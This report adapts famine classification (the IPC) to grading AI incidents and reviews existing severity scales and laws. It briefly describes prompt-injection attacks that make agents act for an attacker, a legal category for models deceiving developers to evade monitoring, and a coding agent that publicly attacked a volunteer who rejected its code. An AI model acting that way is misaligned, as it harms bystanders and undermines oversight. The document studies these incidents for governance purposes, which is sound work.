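# Grading the severity of AI incidents with methods from famine classification

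## What famine classification is and why AI incidents might need something like it

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is the international scale for grading hunger crises. The name also refers to the partnership of UN agencies, charities and intergovernmental bodies that runs it. Analysts place an area in one of five phases, from Minimal to Famine, and donors use the result to decide where aid should go first. *Inside the black box*, a study of how consistent the IPC's assessments are, quotes the G7 governments calling the IPC "the gold standard for food security and nutrition analysis" in 2021.

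AI incidents are events in which an AI system's development, use or failure leads to harm. Several scales grade their severity, but they define their levels differently, and none has the standing of the scale used for famine. Hunger analysts were in a similar position in the early 2000s, which is the main reason to look at the system they built.

### A scale from Somalia

The IPC began as a working tool of the Food Security Analysis Unit for Somalia, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) ran from Nairobi. The unit started using it in February 2004, and its chief technical adviser, Nicholas Haan, wrote the first manual in 2006. The *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Technical Manual Version 1.1* (IPC Global Partners, 2008) explains that people in the field wanted results they could compare across places, evidence outsiders could inspect, and a closer link between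 information and action. The scale therefore had to fit almost any kind of hunger crisis, be simple enough for field staff and meet international standards. Haan called it a "common currency" for humanitarian analysis.

The IPC partnership had eight member organisations in 2008. By the time of its *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) it had 15, including the World Food Programme, UNICEF, Oxfam and regional bodies from Africa and Central America. UN News' *What is famine?* (2024) put the number at 19, with the scale in use in more than 30 countries. The IPC collects no data of its own. Its partners supply surveys of what people eat, measurements of children's arms, death rates and reports of how families are coping. Where nobody can get in, they use phone surveys or satellites. In each country, a working group of officials, UN staff and charities then has to agree on a phase. A finding of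 famine also goes to a small committee of independent experts.

The descriptions below follow *What is the IPC?*, a guide from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded partner of the IPC.

| Phase | Name | A household in this phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | meets its food and other essential needs without unusual or unsustainable measures |
| 2 | Stressed | has just enough food but cannot pay for some other essentials without measures to cope |
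| 3 | Crisis | goes short of food, or eats barely enough by using up the assets it lives on |
| 4 | Emergency | has large gaps in its food, or closes them only by emergency measures and selling off what it owns |
| 5 | Catastrophe or Famine | has an extreme lack of food after trying everything; starvation and death are evident |

Phase 5 has two names because the IPC grades both households and areas. A starving household is in Catastrophe. An area is in Famine only when enough of its households are in Catastrophe and child malnutrition and deaths have also passed fixed cut-offs. People can therefore be starving in an area still classified as Emergency. According to the IPC manual, this can happen because malnutrition and deaths lag behind hunger, or because the worst hunger is confined to a small pocket.

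Most IPC work does not concern famine, according to *The integrated food security phase classification system* (2026). But recent years have been unusually bad. The *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) found that acute food insecurity affected 266 million people in 2025. It also records confirmed famines in parts of Gaza and Sudan, the first time in its ten editions that two famines occurred in one year. An IPC alert on the Food Security Portal (2026), dated 12 October 2026, describes a sharp rise in admissions for severe acute malnutrition in North and South Darfur, Sudan.

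The five phases above belong to the scale for acute food insecurity, which covers hunger that threatens lives or livelihoods now. The IPC has two more scales. One has four levels, from Minimal to Severe, and grades chronic food insecurity, a long-lasting lack of an adequate diet that comes mainly from structural causes. The other has five phases, with different names, and grades acute malnutrition, which shows mostly as dangerous thinness in children. The partners keep the scales separate because each condition needs a different response. Food aid addresses a sudden shortage, safety nets address a lasting one, and dangerously thin children need medical treatment.

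The IPC did not always have separate scales for acute and chronic food insecurity. In the 2006 version, Phase 2 of the single scale was called "Chronically Food Insecure", as if lasting poverty were a stage on the way to famine. The IPC Global Partners renamed it in 2008, and the 2019 manual set out the chronic scale beside the acute one. Anyone designing a scale for AI incidents will also be tempted to combine acute and chronic harms, since some AI harms happen within hours and others build up slowly across millions of users.

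### Severity, magnitude and confidence

A phase describes severity, or how bad conditions are for the people in it. The IPC separately estimates magnitude, the number of people affected. The 266 million in the global report is a magnitude. It counts everyone in Crisis or worse, so it includes both a family that has sold its last goat and a family that is starving. A famine in one town would be more severe than a Crisis across half a country, even if it affected far fewer people.

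Analysts also label their confidence in the evidence, separately from severity. According to FEWS NET, they classify a famine "with solid evidence" when clear evidence shows that food, malnutrition and deaths have all passed their cut-offs. They classify it "with reasonable evidence" when clear evidence covers two of the three and other information suggests that the remaining one has probably been passed too. Both labels mean the same severity, but the 2021 manual's term for the second, "Famine Likely", probably made it easier to mistake for a milder famine.

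Writers on AI often combine the severity of a harm with the number of people it affects. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for assessing AI risk, defines severity as the "magnitude or intensity" of negative impacts. In the scale that experts used for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the top level of physical harm starts at a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence, so severity depends on the number of victims.

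A single score from 1 to 5 can hide the difference between how badly people were harmed (severity) and how many were harmed (magnitude). Suppose a chatbot's advice contributes to one person's death, and a billing system overcharges two million customers by three dollars each. The first harm is as severe as possible but affects one person, while the second is trivial for each customer but very widespread. The score has to rank one case above the other, and later readers can't tell from it which kind of harm it represents. If the only evidence about the death were an allegation in a lawsuit, a cautious grader might lower its score to 3, and the doubt about the evidence would then look like a judgement that the harm was moderate.

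### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Definitions of the thing to be graded come mainly from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote them up after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four groups of harm:

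- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI incident is broad. It counts psychological harm as harm to health, and a developer who trains a model on copyrighted material may have caused an incident before anyone uses the model. An incident is serious if it involves a death, serious harm to health, or comparable harm in another category. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

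An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. The list of harms is the same, but the harm has not happened. Perset and Aranda also count near misses as hazards. That is defensible as a filing rule, but a near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm and did not, so it is over, while other hazards could still cause harm. Aviation authorities investigate near misses to learn what could go wrong on later flights, but a hazard that is still present also needs someone to remove it.

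*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows the gap between actual and possible harm. A platform for AI agents had left its database exposed. On a five-level scale, the harm that occurred rated 2 to 3, and the harm that could have followed if someone had exploited the exposure rated 4 to 5. Both grades are right, and their average would describe neither the actual nor the possible harm.

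The OECD's reporting form uses a single question to record both whether harm occurred and how bad it was or might have been. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 questions, seven of them compulsory. One of the seven is severity, and the options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". The number of people affected goes in an optional field. Supporting material is compulsory, but no question asks the reporter to grade its reliability.

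A warning that a model has become *able* to cause harm is further removed still. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can guide a novice through the hard steps of making a pathogen. Nobody is hurt, nothing has leaked, and the test may be the only event to report. Developers handle such findings with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards are needed. One could stretch the OECD's word "circumstance" to cover this, and Perset and Aranda allow that a hazard can lie in the design or training of a system. But someone grading an incident asks who suffered and how badly, while someone grading a capability has to ask what the model can do, who could get hold of it and what would stop them, and the victims are hypothetical.

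IPC analysts can also forecast a famine before it begins, by issuing a projection. A projection still covers particular people in a particular place over a stated period. I would not expect the method to work unchanged for warnings about AI capabilities, which should probably have their own scale, as chronic hunger now does.

### What the levels would be for

Part of the demand for severity levels comes from the number of cases. The OECD's public monitor scans the news every day and uses language models to sort about 1,000 AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts the result at around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Even the lower figure means more than 3,000 cases a year, too many for a regulator to treat alike.

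Comparing incidents over time also requires severity levels, because a rising count can mean more harm or just a larger number of minor incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), researchers compared a monthly count of self-driving-vehicle incidents with a version that weighted each incident by severity. Lacking a better measure, they used analysts' ratings of each incident's impact on national security as severity grades. They acknowledged that these ratings may not match how bad a crash was, and asked that future reports include a validated scale, such as the one in road safety that runs from property damage only to death.

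Severity levels also determine who must be told about an incident. The EU's AI Act requires reporting of a "serious incident". Gomez and colleagues sort cases into three outcomes: "escalate" for those that need international coordination, "alert" for those that warrant shared information or support, and "discard" for the rest.

Severity levels work only if each one means the same thing to everyone who uses it. The OECD leaves each jurisdiction free to define seriousness, which Perset and Aranda call highly dependent on context. That made agreement among governments easier, but it also means that the same event can be serious in one country and ordinary in the next. The IPC's founders set out to end this kind of mismatch in hunger analysis.

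AI harms may not fit on a single scale. As FEWS NET describes hunger, households face growing food gaps, then acute malnutrition rises, then deaths rise, so a higher phase means a later stage of the same process. A privacy breach and a power cut are not stages of one process, so a designer must either compare unlike harms by judgement or write a separate scale for each kind.

No published work appears to propose the IPC as a model for grading AI incidents or capabilities. Proposals for AI borrow mostly from public health, finance, nuclear safety and aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for instance, draws lessons from nine case studies in safety-critical industries. Gomez and colleagues take the idea of triggers that apply before any harm occurs from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single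 case of smallpox. They take the practice of adding up small incidents that share a root cause from EU financial regulation.

Famine classification has not been tried on AI incidents, so whether it would suit them is a design question. In the fields already used as models, whoever reports an incident usually has the facts, as a hospital does about its patient or a bank about its outage. Famine analysts usually work from partial, second-hand and sometimes contradictory evidence, and they still have to settle on a level that governments will act on. Anyone who grades AI incidents from news reports, court filings and company statements is in much the same position.

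## The severity scales and reporting rules that AI already has

Language models already grade the severity of AI incidents from news stories and other accounts of harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, collects these accounts. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that gives a language model every account of an incident and records how severe each kind of harm was. A public tracker that uses the tool now covers about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Other researchers have written severity scales for forecasting AI risks and for grading what AI agents do, and a few governments have passed laws that require developers to report the worst events. Nobody has to act on the levels in the scales, and the laws mostly sort events into only two groups, reportable and not.

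### The MIT tracker

The tracker's model first summarises the accounts and lists the harms they mention by category. A second call to the model then rates the severity of each harm. Mylius kept the original accounts out of the second call because commentary in them had led to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for every rating, so a reader can trace where a bad one came from.

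Mylius took the categories from a framework for describing AI harms published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which had left severity to later versions. The original ten categories covered physical harm, lost money, damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment of groups, and harm to civil rights, democracy and privacy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now lists 13, with the addition of psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Severity in each category runs from 1 (Negligible) to 5 (Catastrophic).

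Each incident gets a separate rating in every category. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian can be rated Substantial for physical harm and Negligible for privacy. Raters therefore do not have to rank a privacy breach against a power cut, and Mylius does not claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm.

Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a rating one or two points away from what a human reader would give, most often in categories without numerical criteria. On a scale from 1 to 5, two points can separate an injury from a mass-casualty event. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the study supporting this.

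A rating of 5 does not trigger any action. Mylius called the tracker a proof of concept and asked to hear from people who might use its output for policy or research. The tracker also rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs.

### The levels in the Delphi study

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a version of the same five levels to forecast harm. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over the five levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech, a research group involved in the study, has published the full definitions. The table shows three of the ten categories.

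| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | none, or minor injuries | under $10,000 | none, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
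| 4 Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | data on more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | a total surveillance state, or a global loss of privacy |

The definitions leave a gap between levels and put very different harms at the same level. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because Severe stops at $10 billion and Catastrophic starts at $100 billion. A leak of two million people's records is Severe, and so is a disaster that kills half a million people. The experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a risk of large data leaks could score as high as a risk of mass death. Even among disasters measured by deaths, Severe covers everything from about a hundred deaths to a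 million.

The study acknowledges that levels with the same number may not be equally bad. Its example is authoritarian lock-in, which shares the top level with a million deaths but might be closer in severity to a hundred million. It also warns that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10 percent line it uses for comparison. Such changes could affect its best-known result, that experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

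One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten categories covered harm to an AI system. Experts had to adapt the column on human and civil rights instead. They found this hard, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The study's main charts omit those ratings.

### Harm Severity Levels

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has a severity scale for harms that an AI system could cause, rather than for incidents that have already happened. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and aerospace for estimating how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. An assessor or a team imagines ways the system could cause harm, and gives each scenario a likelihood and one of six Harm Severity Levels. The levels have definitions for deaths, money, jobs, the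 environment, international relations and social order.

| Level | Name | Deaths, from | An example given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | a bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 | a plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | the Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | the Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | a third world war |

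The boundaries come from a formula. It uses the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Write F(8) for the eighth number, which is 21. The top of level *n* is then the product F(8) × F(9) × … × F(*n* + 7), rounded:

- Level 1 ends at F(8) = 21, which rounds to 20.
- Level 2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714, which rounds to 700.
- Level 3 ends at 714 × 55 = 39,270, which rounds to 40,000.

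Each level ends where the next begins. Level 4 ends at about 3.5 million deaths and level 5 at about 500 million. For level 6, the formula gives an upper limit of about 117 billion deaths, more than ten times the number of people alive, so in practice the level has no upper limit.

Because the multiplier grows each time (34, 55, 89, 144), every level is wider than the one below it, even in proportion. Wisakanto and colleagues justify this on the grounds that AI harms can cascade from a local accident to a global one. They also say they chose where to start in the sequence so that the results would be practical. The formula therefore spaces the levels systematically but gives no evidence that something changes at 700 deaths.

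They then converted deaths into equivalent amounts of other harms. At the lower levels, the printed figures work out to about $10 million and 300 long-term job losses per death. Two entries don't fit these rates. Level 4 starts at $40 billion in damage instead of $400 billion, and level 5 starts at 15,000 job losses, far fewer than the 200,000 for level 3. Both look like misprints, but an assessor who relied on the job figures alone could place the same layoffs in level 2 or level 5.

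A grid combines a harm's severity level with its likelihood to give a risk level from 0 to 9. A harm at severity level 1 with at least a 1 in 10 chance gets a 4, as does a harm at severity level 4 with a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. These risk levels go on a report card for the AI system. Wisakanto and colleagues present the report card as one input to a decision, alongside other evidence and the decision-maker's criteria for acceptable risk.

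### A scale for what AI agents do

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for instance to send email or delete files. Attackers can hide instructions in a document that the agent will read, and safety tests usually record only whether such an attack succeeded. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) objects that this measure scores an agent that saved a note in the user's own files the same as one that gave an outsider access to a sensitive document, and proposes grading the worst thing the agent did instead.

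| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | nothing harmful: it refused, or did only the user's own task |
| L1 | tried a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | completed a reversible action that affected only the user |
| L3 | completed an irreversible action that affected only the user |
| L4 | affected another party, an external address or something shared |
| L5 | gave someone new access or powers |
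| L6 | completed a chain of harmful actions, each worse than the last |

A program assigns the level by reading the log of the agent's actions, looking up each tool in a table of effects, and counting only the actions that served the attacker's stated aim. Three language models then graded a sample of the same logs without seeing the program's answers. Their levels matched the program's in 86 to 97 percent of cases. The main failure was at the top of the scale, where all three models graded every L6 chain as L4, although the tests produced only three such chains.

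These raters had an easier task than the MIT tracker's model because the log was complete and the level depended on a few factual questions, such as whether the action could be undone and whether it reached anyone else. But the scale doesn't account for what was at stake. An agent rates L4 whether it sends an attacker a lunch menu or a patient's file.

The grades changed the verdict on two defences. One took dangerous tools away from the agent and cut the success rate of attacks from 40 percent to zero, yet one episode in 55 still reached L4 through a tool the defence had left available. The other marked untrusted text so that the agent could recognise it. The success rate of attacks fell from 48 to 40 percent, while episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. Three episodes are too few to prove that the defence made the worst cases more common, but a developer who saw only the success rate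 would have had no reason to check.

### How incidents spread over the levels

On most of these scales, the recorded cases are concentrated in one or two levels. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the MIT tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents, or 78 percent, were at level 1 and ten were at level 5. The tracker uses level 1, Negligible, both for small losses and for incidents with no reported loss, so the 78 percent includes many incidents that did not involve money. By the dollar figures in the Delphi study, each of the ten level 5 incidents would have cost at least $100 billion, so either the tracker's thresholds are much lower or the model overrated some of them.

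Ratings for direct environmental harm are even more skewed. An earlier view of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* showed only one incident rated above Negligible.

Statistics on ratings like these can mislead. Giudici and colleagues calculated an index of how unevenly the incidents in each category spread over the five levels, and they suggest that categories with high values may deserve closer attention. Environmental harm had the highest value, 0.461, because almost all its incidents were rated Negligible. The formula gives 0.462 to a category whose incidents all sit in a single level. They do caution that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity. For direct harms, a simpler measure in their paper that takes account of the order of the levels ranked malicious content first and environmental harm last.

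*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports the same bunching among self-driving incidents. Of 75 incidents, 33 were Negligible, 39 Minor, three Substantial and none Severe, which puts 96 percent in the bottom two levels. The paper acknowledges that its severity analysis therefore had "limited discriminatory power".

It is reasonable for many incidents to be rated minor, as most road accidents are minor too, but some serious cases also received low ratings. The set included two well-known crashes that each killed one person, one involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and one involving an Uber test car in 2018, and neither was rated Severe. The three cases rated Substantial included allegations that Tesla had misrepresented what its driving software could do. This is probably because the ratings measured impact on national security, but anyone who used them to find the worst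 crashes would have missed both fatal ones.

The misplaced cases also affected the trend. The researchers weighted the four levels 1, 3, 10 and 50 and found that weighted severity rose slightly over the decade, just short of statistical significance. If the two fatal crashes had counted as Severe, they would have added nearly a hundred points to the early years of a series that totalled 180. On a rough calculation, that would turn the rise into a slight fall.

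Owiredu-Ashley's test results also clustered at a few levels. Of 410 episodes, 316 were at L0. Of the other 94, 79 were at L4 and none were at L1 or L2. The seven levels therefore worked almost like a pass-or-fail mark, although this partly reflects the narrow set of attacks in the test.

The forecasting scales are also poorly suited to grading real events, because their upper levels are meant for wars and pandemics. If level 5 starts at a million deaths, almost every AI incident so far falls into the lowest three levels, which leaves a regulator only those three for telling the incidents apart.

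### Legal triggers

Two legal definitions matter most, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set them side by side. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
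- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The threshold varies by type of incident. A power cut must be both serious and irreversible, while any breach of fundamental-rights law counts, however small. The definition sets no casualty or damage figures beyond a single death.

Article 73 of the Act gives a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption, ten days to report a death, and 15 days otherwise. These deadlines are the closest the Act comes to grades, but they depend on the type of harm, so a provider has ten days whether one person dies or a thousand do.

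A separate reporting duty in Article 55 has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a defined class of providers now reports directly to the EU's AI Office instead of through member states, with the same deadlines, under a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

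California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers only developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. A "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
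- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

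The list is inconsistent about possible harm. A model that deceives its developer can be reportable before anyone is hurt, but the theft of a frontier model's weights is not a critical safety incident until it leads to injury or death. By then the developer may have no way of knowing that its model was involved.

New York followed California in December 2025, when its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law. Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to $1 billion in damage. The final text drops that test and adopts California's definition. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares emergency rules for AI, notes that New York's law still differs in allowing 72 hours for a report and in setting fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations,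 against a maximum of $1 million in California.

Almost every system treats a single death differently. In the Delphi study it is Substantial, the third of five levels. Among the Harm Severity Levels it is Marginal but non-trivial, the lowest of six. An older CSET scale in the AI Incident Database graded an event as Severe, the second-highest level, if a small number of people died or almost died. Under the EU Act one death is a serious incident. California requires a report if the death results from a breach of the model's weights or a loss of control, but normally not if it results from a chatbot's bad advice.

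A company's lawyers can apply a yes-or-no trigger quickly, and a developer can't argue an event down from a 4 to a 3. But the trigger doesn't help the authority that receives the reports decide which to open first. The three outcomes in the stress test by Gomez and colleagues (escalate, alert and discard) would help more, but they come from a research exercise. Sidhu and colleagues describe severity levels as part of good incident detection inside companies, where they route an alert to the right response. They also find that the field has no standard classification system, so one company's top level may not match another's.

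Much of the world has no rule on when to report a serious AI incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* looked for such rules and made 105 records. Only 27 describe a provision that requires or recommends a report, and the other 78 confirm that no such provision exists. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions across the areas of AI governance that the study covers, but only two on reporting serious incidents.

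## What is graded, a population over a period or a single event

Most AI scales and laws grade single events. IPC analysts grade a population by how well the people of a given area can feed themselves during a given period. No particular event is required. A drought, a war or a doubling of bread prices can put a district in Phase 4, but so can a slow decline in which no single month stands out.

### The unit the IPC grades

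The IPC manual's definition of acute food insecurity applies "regardless of the causes, context or duration", so analysts don't have to show what caused the hunger. But they count malnutrition and deaths only where lack of food is a likely explanation, which leaves out people killed by bombs.

The usual unit is an area, such as a district. Analysts can also divide the population into groups of households in similar circumstances, such as displaced people, subsistence farmers or the poorest. They may classify only some of the groups, but they can publish a full table of how many people are in each phase only if the classified groups add up to the whole population.

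Every classification also has a validity period, from a few weeks to a year, depending on how stable the situation is and what decision-makers need. If conditions change before the period ends, analysts may have to update or redo the classification. An incident rating doesn't expire. It may be corrected in light of new evidence, but safer roads today don't make a 2018 crash less severe.

Analysts grade conditions as they find them, including the effects of any aid. A district can be in Phase 2 only because food aid keeps it from getting worse, so the map marks places where at least a quarter of households get a quarter or more of their calories from aid. A grade for AI harm would need a similar mark, because users may be safe only as long as a developer keeps a safeguard in place.

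### The 20 percent rule

People in one district can be in all five phases at once, and the 20 percent rule turns that spread into one phase for the area. Analysts choose the most severe phase that at least 20 percent of the people are in, counting those in worse phases. Suppose a survey finds the following:

| Phase | Share of people in it | Share in it or worse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 percent | 8 percent |
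| 4 | 15 percent | 23 percent |
| 3 | 40 percent | 63 percent |
| 1 and 2 | 37 percent | 100 percent |

Only 8 percent of people are in Phase 5, which is below the 20 percent threshold. Another 15 percent are in Phase 4, so 23 percent are in Phase 4 or worse and the area is classified as Emergency. If 100,000 people live there, 8,000 of them are in Catastrophe. If conditions improved for 4,000 people in Phase 4 and they moved to Phase 3, the share in Phase 4 or worse would drop to 19 percent and the area would be classified as Crisis, although the same 8,000 people would still be starving.

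The manual tells analysts to publish the number of people in each phase where they can, and to draw attention to households in Catastrophe when the area is not in Famine. An area may stay out of Famine because fewer than 20 percent of its people are in Catastrophe (IPC 2025). In Gaza in June 2024, for example, the verdict was a risk of famine, although about 343,000 people, 15 percent of the population, were in Catastrophe and another 29 percent were in Emergency, according to World Peace Foundation's *IPC FRC cases* (2024).

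The grade depends heavily on where analysts draw the boundary of the area they are grading. In July 2024 about 755,000 people in Sudan were in Catastrophe, only 1.6 percent of the country's population, yet reviewers found Famine with reasonable evidence in Darfur. A single grade for the whole of Sudan would have hidden that famine.

To stop analysts from drawing ever smaller units, the IPC allows a Famine classification only for an area or household group of at least 10,000 people. Above that size, analysts can split an area when conditions differ within it. About three-quarters of the people of Pibor county in South Sudan lived in its western part, so analysts could have applied the western data to the whole county. IPC (2020) reports that the review committee decided against this because people in the east made their living differently and had suffered differently from floods and fighting.

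### Ten AI incidents put to the test

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, give the full framework behind the stress test described earlier. They wanted to know when an AI incident needs cooperation between governments. From AI laws and the rules of other industries they drew up 27 possible criteria and cut them to eight, which an assessor works through in order:

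1. Was an AI system a cause? If the evidence is weak, the assessor keeps the case open and looks for more.
2. Is the system in scope, or does an exclusion such as military use apply?
3. Has the system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, have the weights of a dangerous model been stolen and not contained, or has the developer lost the confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down?
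4. Does the case share a root cause with other recent cases? If so, the assessor grades them together.
5. Has there been harm in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale?
6. Do governments need to work together to contain the harm or respond to its spread across borders?
7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others?
8. Was it a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5, through a fault that other systems might share?

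Any of the three conditions in question 3 leads straight to escalation, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Questions 5 to 7 can also lead to escalation, and question 8 leads to an alert. Gomez and colleagues applied the list to ten documented cases and variations on each. Five of the ten cases led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded.

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
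| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | a severe attack with a clear role for AI |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without their consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | many smaller harms taken together |
| Chatbot users showed signs of serious mental distress | Escalate | harm in many countries, some of it irreversible |
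| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate | linked incidents graded as a cluster |
| A Russian network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate | part of the same cluster, and hard to remove from trained models |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | near miss |
| An AI coding agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert | limited harm, but a warning about other agents |
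| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | no confirmed link to AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to pick targets | Discard | military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

The framework worked best on cases with a clear beginning and a traceable role for AI, such as the spying campaign. The decisions to discard cases are less convincing. The targeting systems probably did the most severe harm of the ten cases, and Gomez and colleagues suggest that an assessor should be able to refer such a case elsewhere. But they also write, in explaining question 2, that the framework excludes no domain, so the case should have gone on to question 3. The ricin case depended on whether a chatbot helped make the poison. If police had confirmed that it did, question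 3 would have escalated the case at once.

Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases to probe the difficult areas, and they acknowledge that ten are too few to cover every kind of AI risk. Five cases were escalated, but that proportion should not be expected elsewhere, and two of the five overlap because the propaganda websites belong to the Russian campaign. The researchers also made the judgements themselves, while companies, police or armed forces still held much of the evidence, so other assessors might have decided differently. Nobody had established beforehand which cases deserved escalation, so the test shows where the questions were hard to answer but can't give an error rate.

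### Why current rules miss cases

The stress test led Gomez and colleagues to four features of reporting rules that could let serious cases go unnoticed:

- Some rules wait for confirmed harm, as California's does after a theft of model weights.
- Rules assess incidents one at a time. A single fake image may rate 2 or 3, and no rule requires anyone to add up the rest.
- Some thresholds use legal terms that nobody can test quickly. Before a developer could apply the EU's wording on breaches of fundamental-rights law, someone would have to list the obligations, decide what breaks each one and turn that into signs visible in the developer's data.
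- Rules expect an event with a beginning and an end, and some harms are standing conditions, which continue at a low level across many people.

Developers are usually the first to see a hazard, and they have the least incentive to report it. Gomez and colleagues cite this as a reason for mandatory reporting. Even a mandatory rule must define what counts as one reportable case, and nobody has settled how to do that for an ongoing condition.

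### Half a million people and no incident

Psychological harm among chatbot users is the main example of a standing condition. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that the company's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. That makes about 560,000 people a week, which Gomez and colleagues round to 500,000.

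They also describe the 0.07 percent as including suicidal thinking, but OpenAI estimated that separately. It found that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts each of these two groups at about 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

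These figures count people in distress, but the chatbot may not have caused or worsened their condition. OpenAI notes that such symptoms occur in every society. An IPC analyst excludes deaths that hunger did not cause, and an analyst of AI harm would likewise need to know how many of these people would have been just as ill without the chatbot. Nobody can determine this for an individual user. Gomez and colleagues suggest asking instead whether a particular pattern of use is associated with a higher rate of harm than normal.

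Even if the chatbot had harmed every one of them, their share would have to be nearly 300 times larger to meet the 20 percent rule. Yet the group is 56 times the size of the smallest population that the IPC will classify in Famine.

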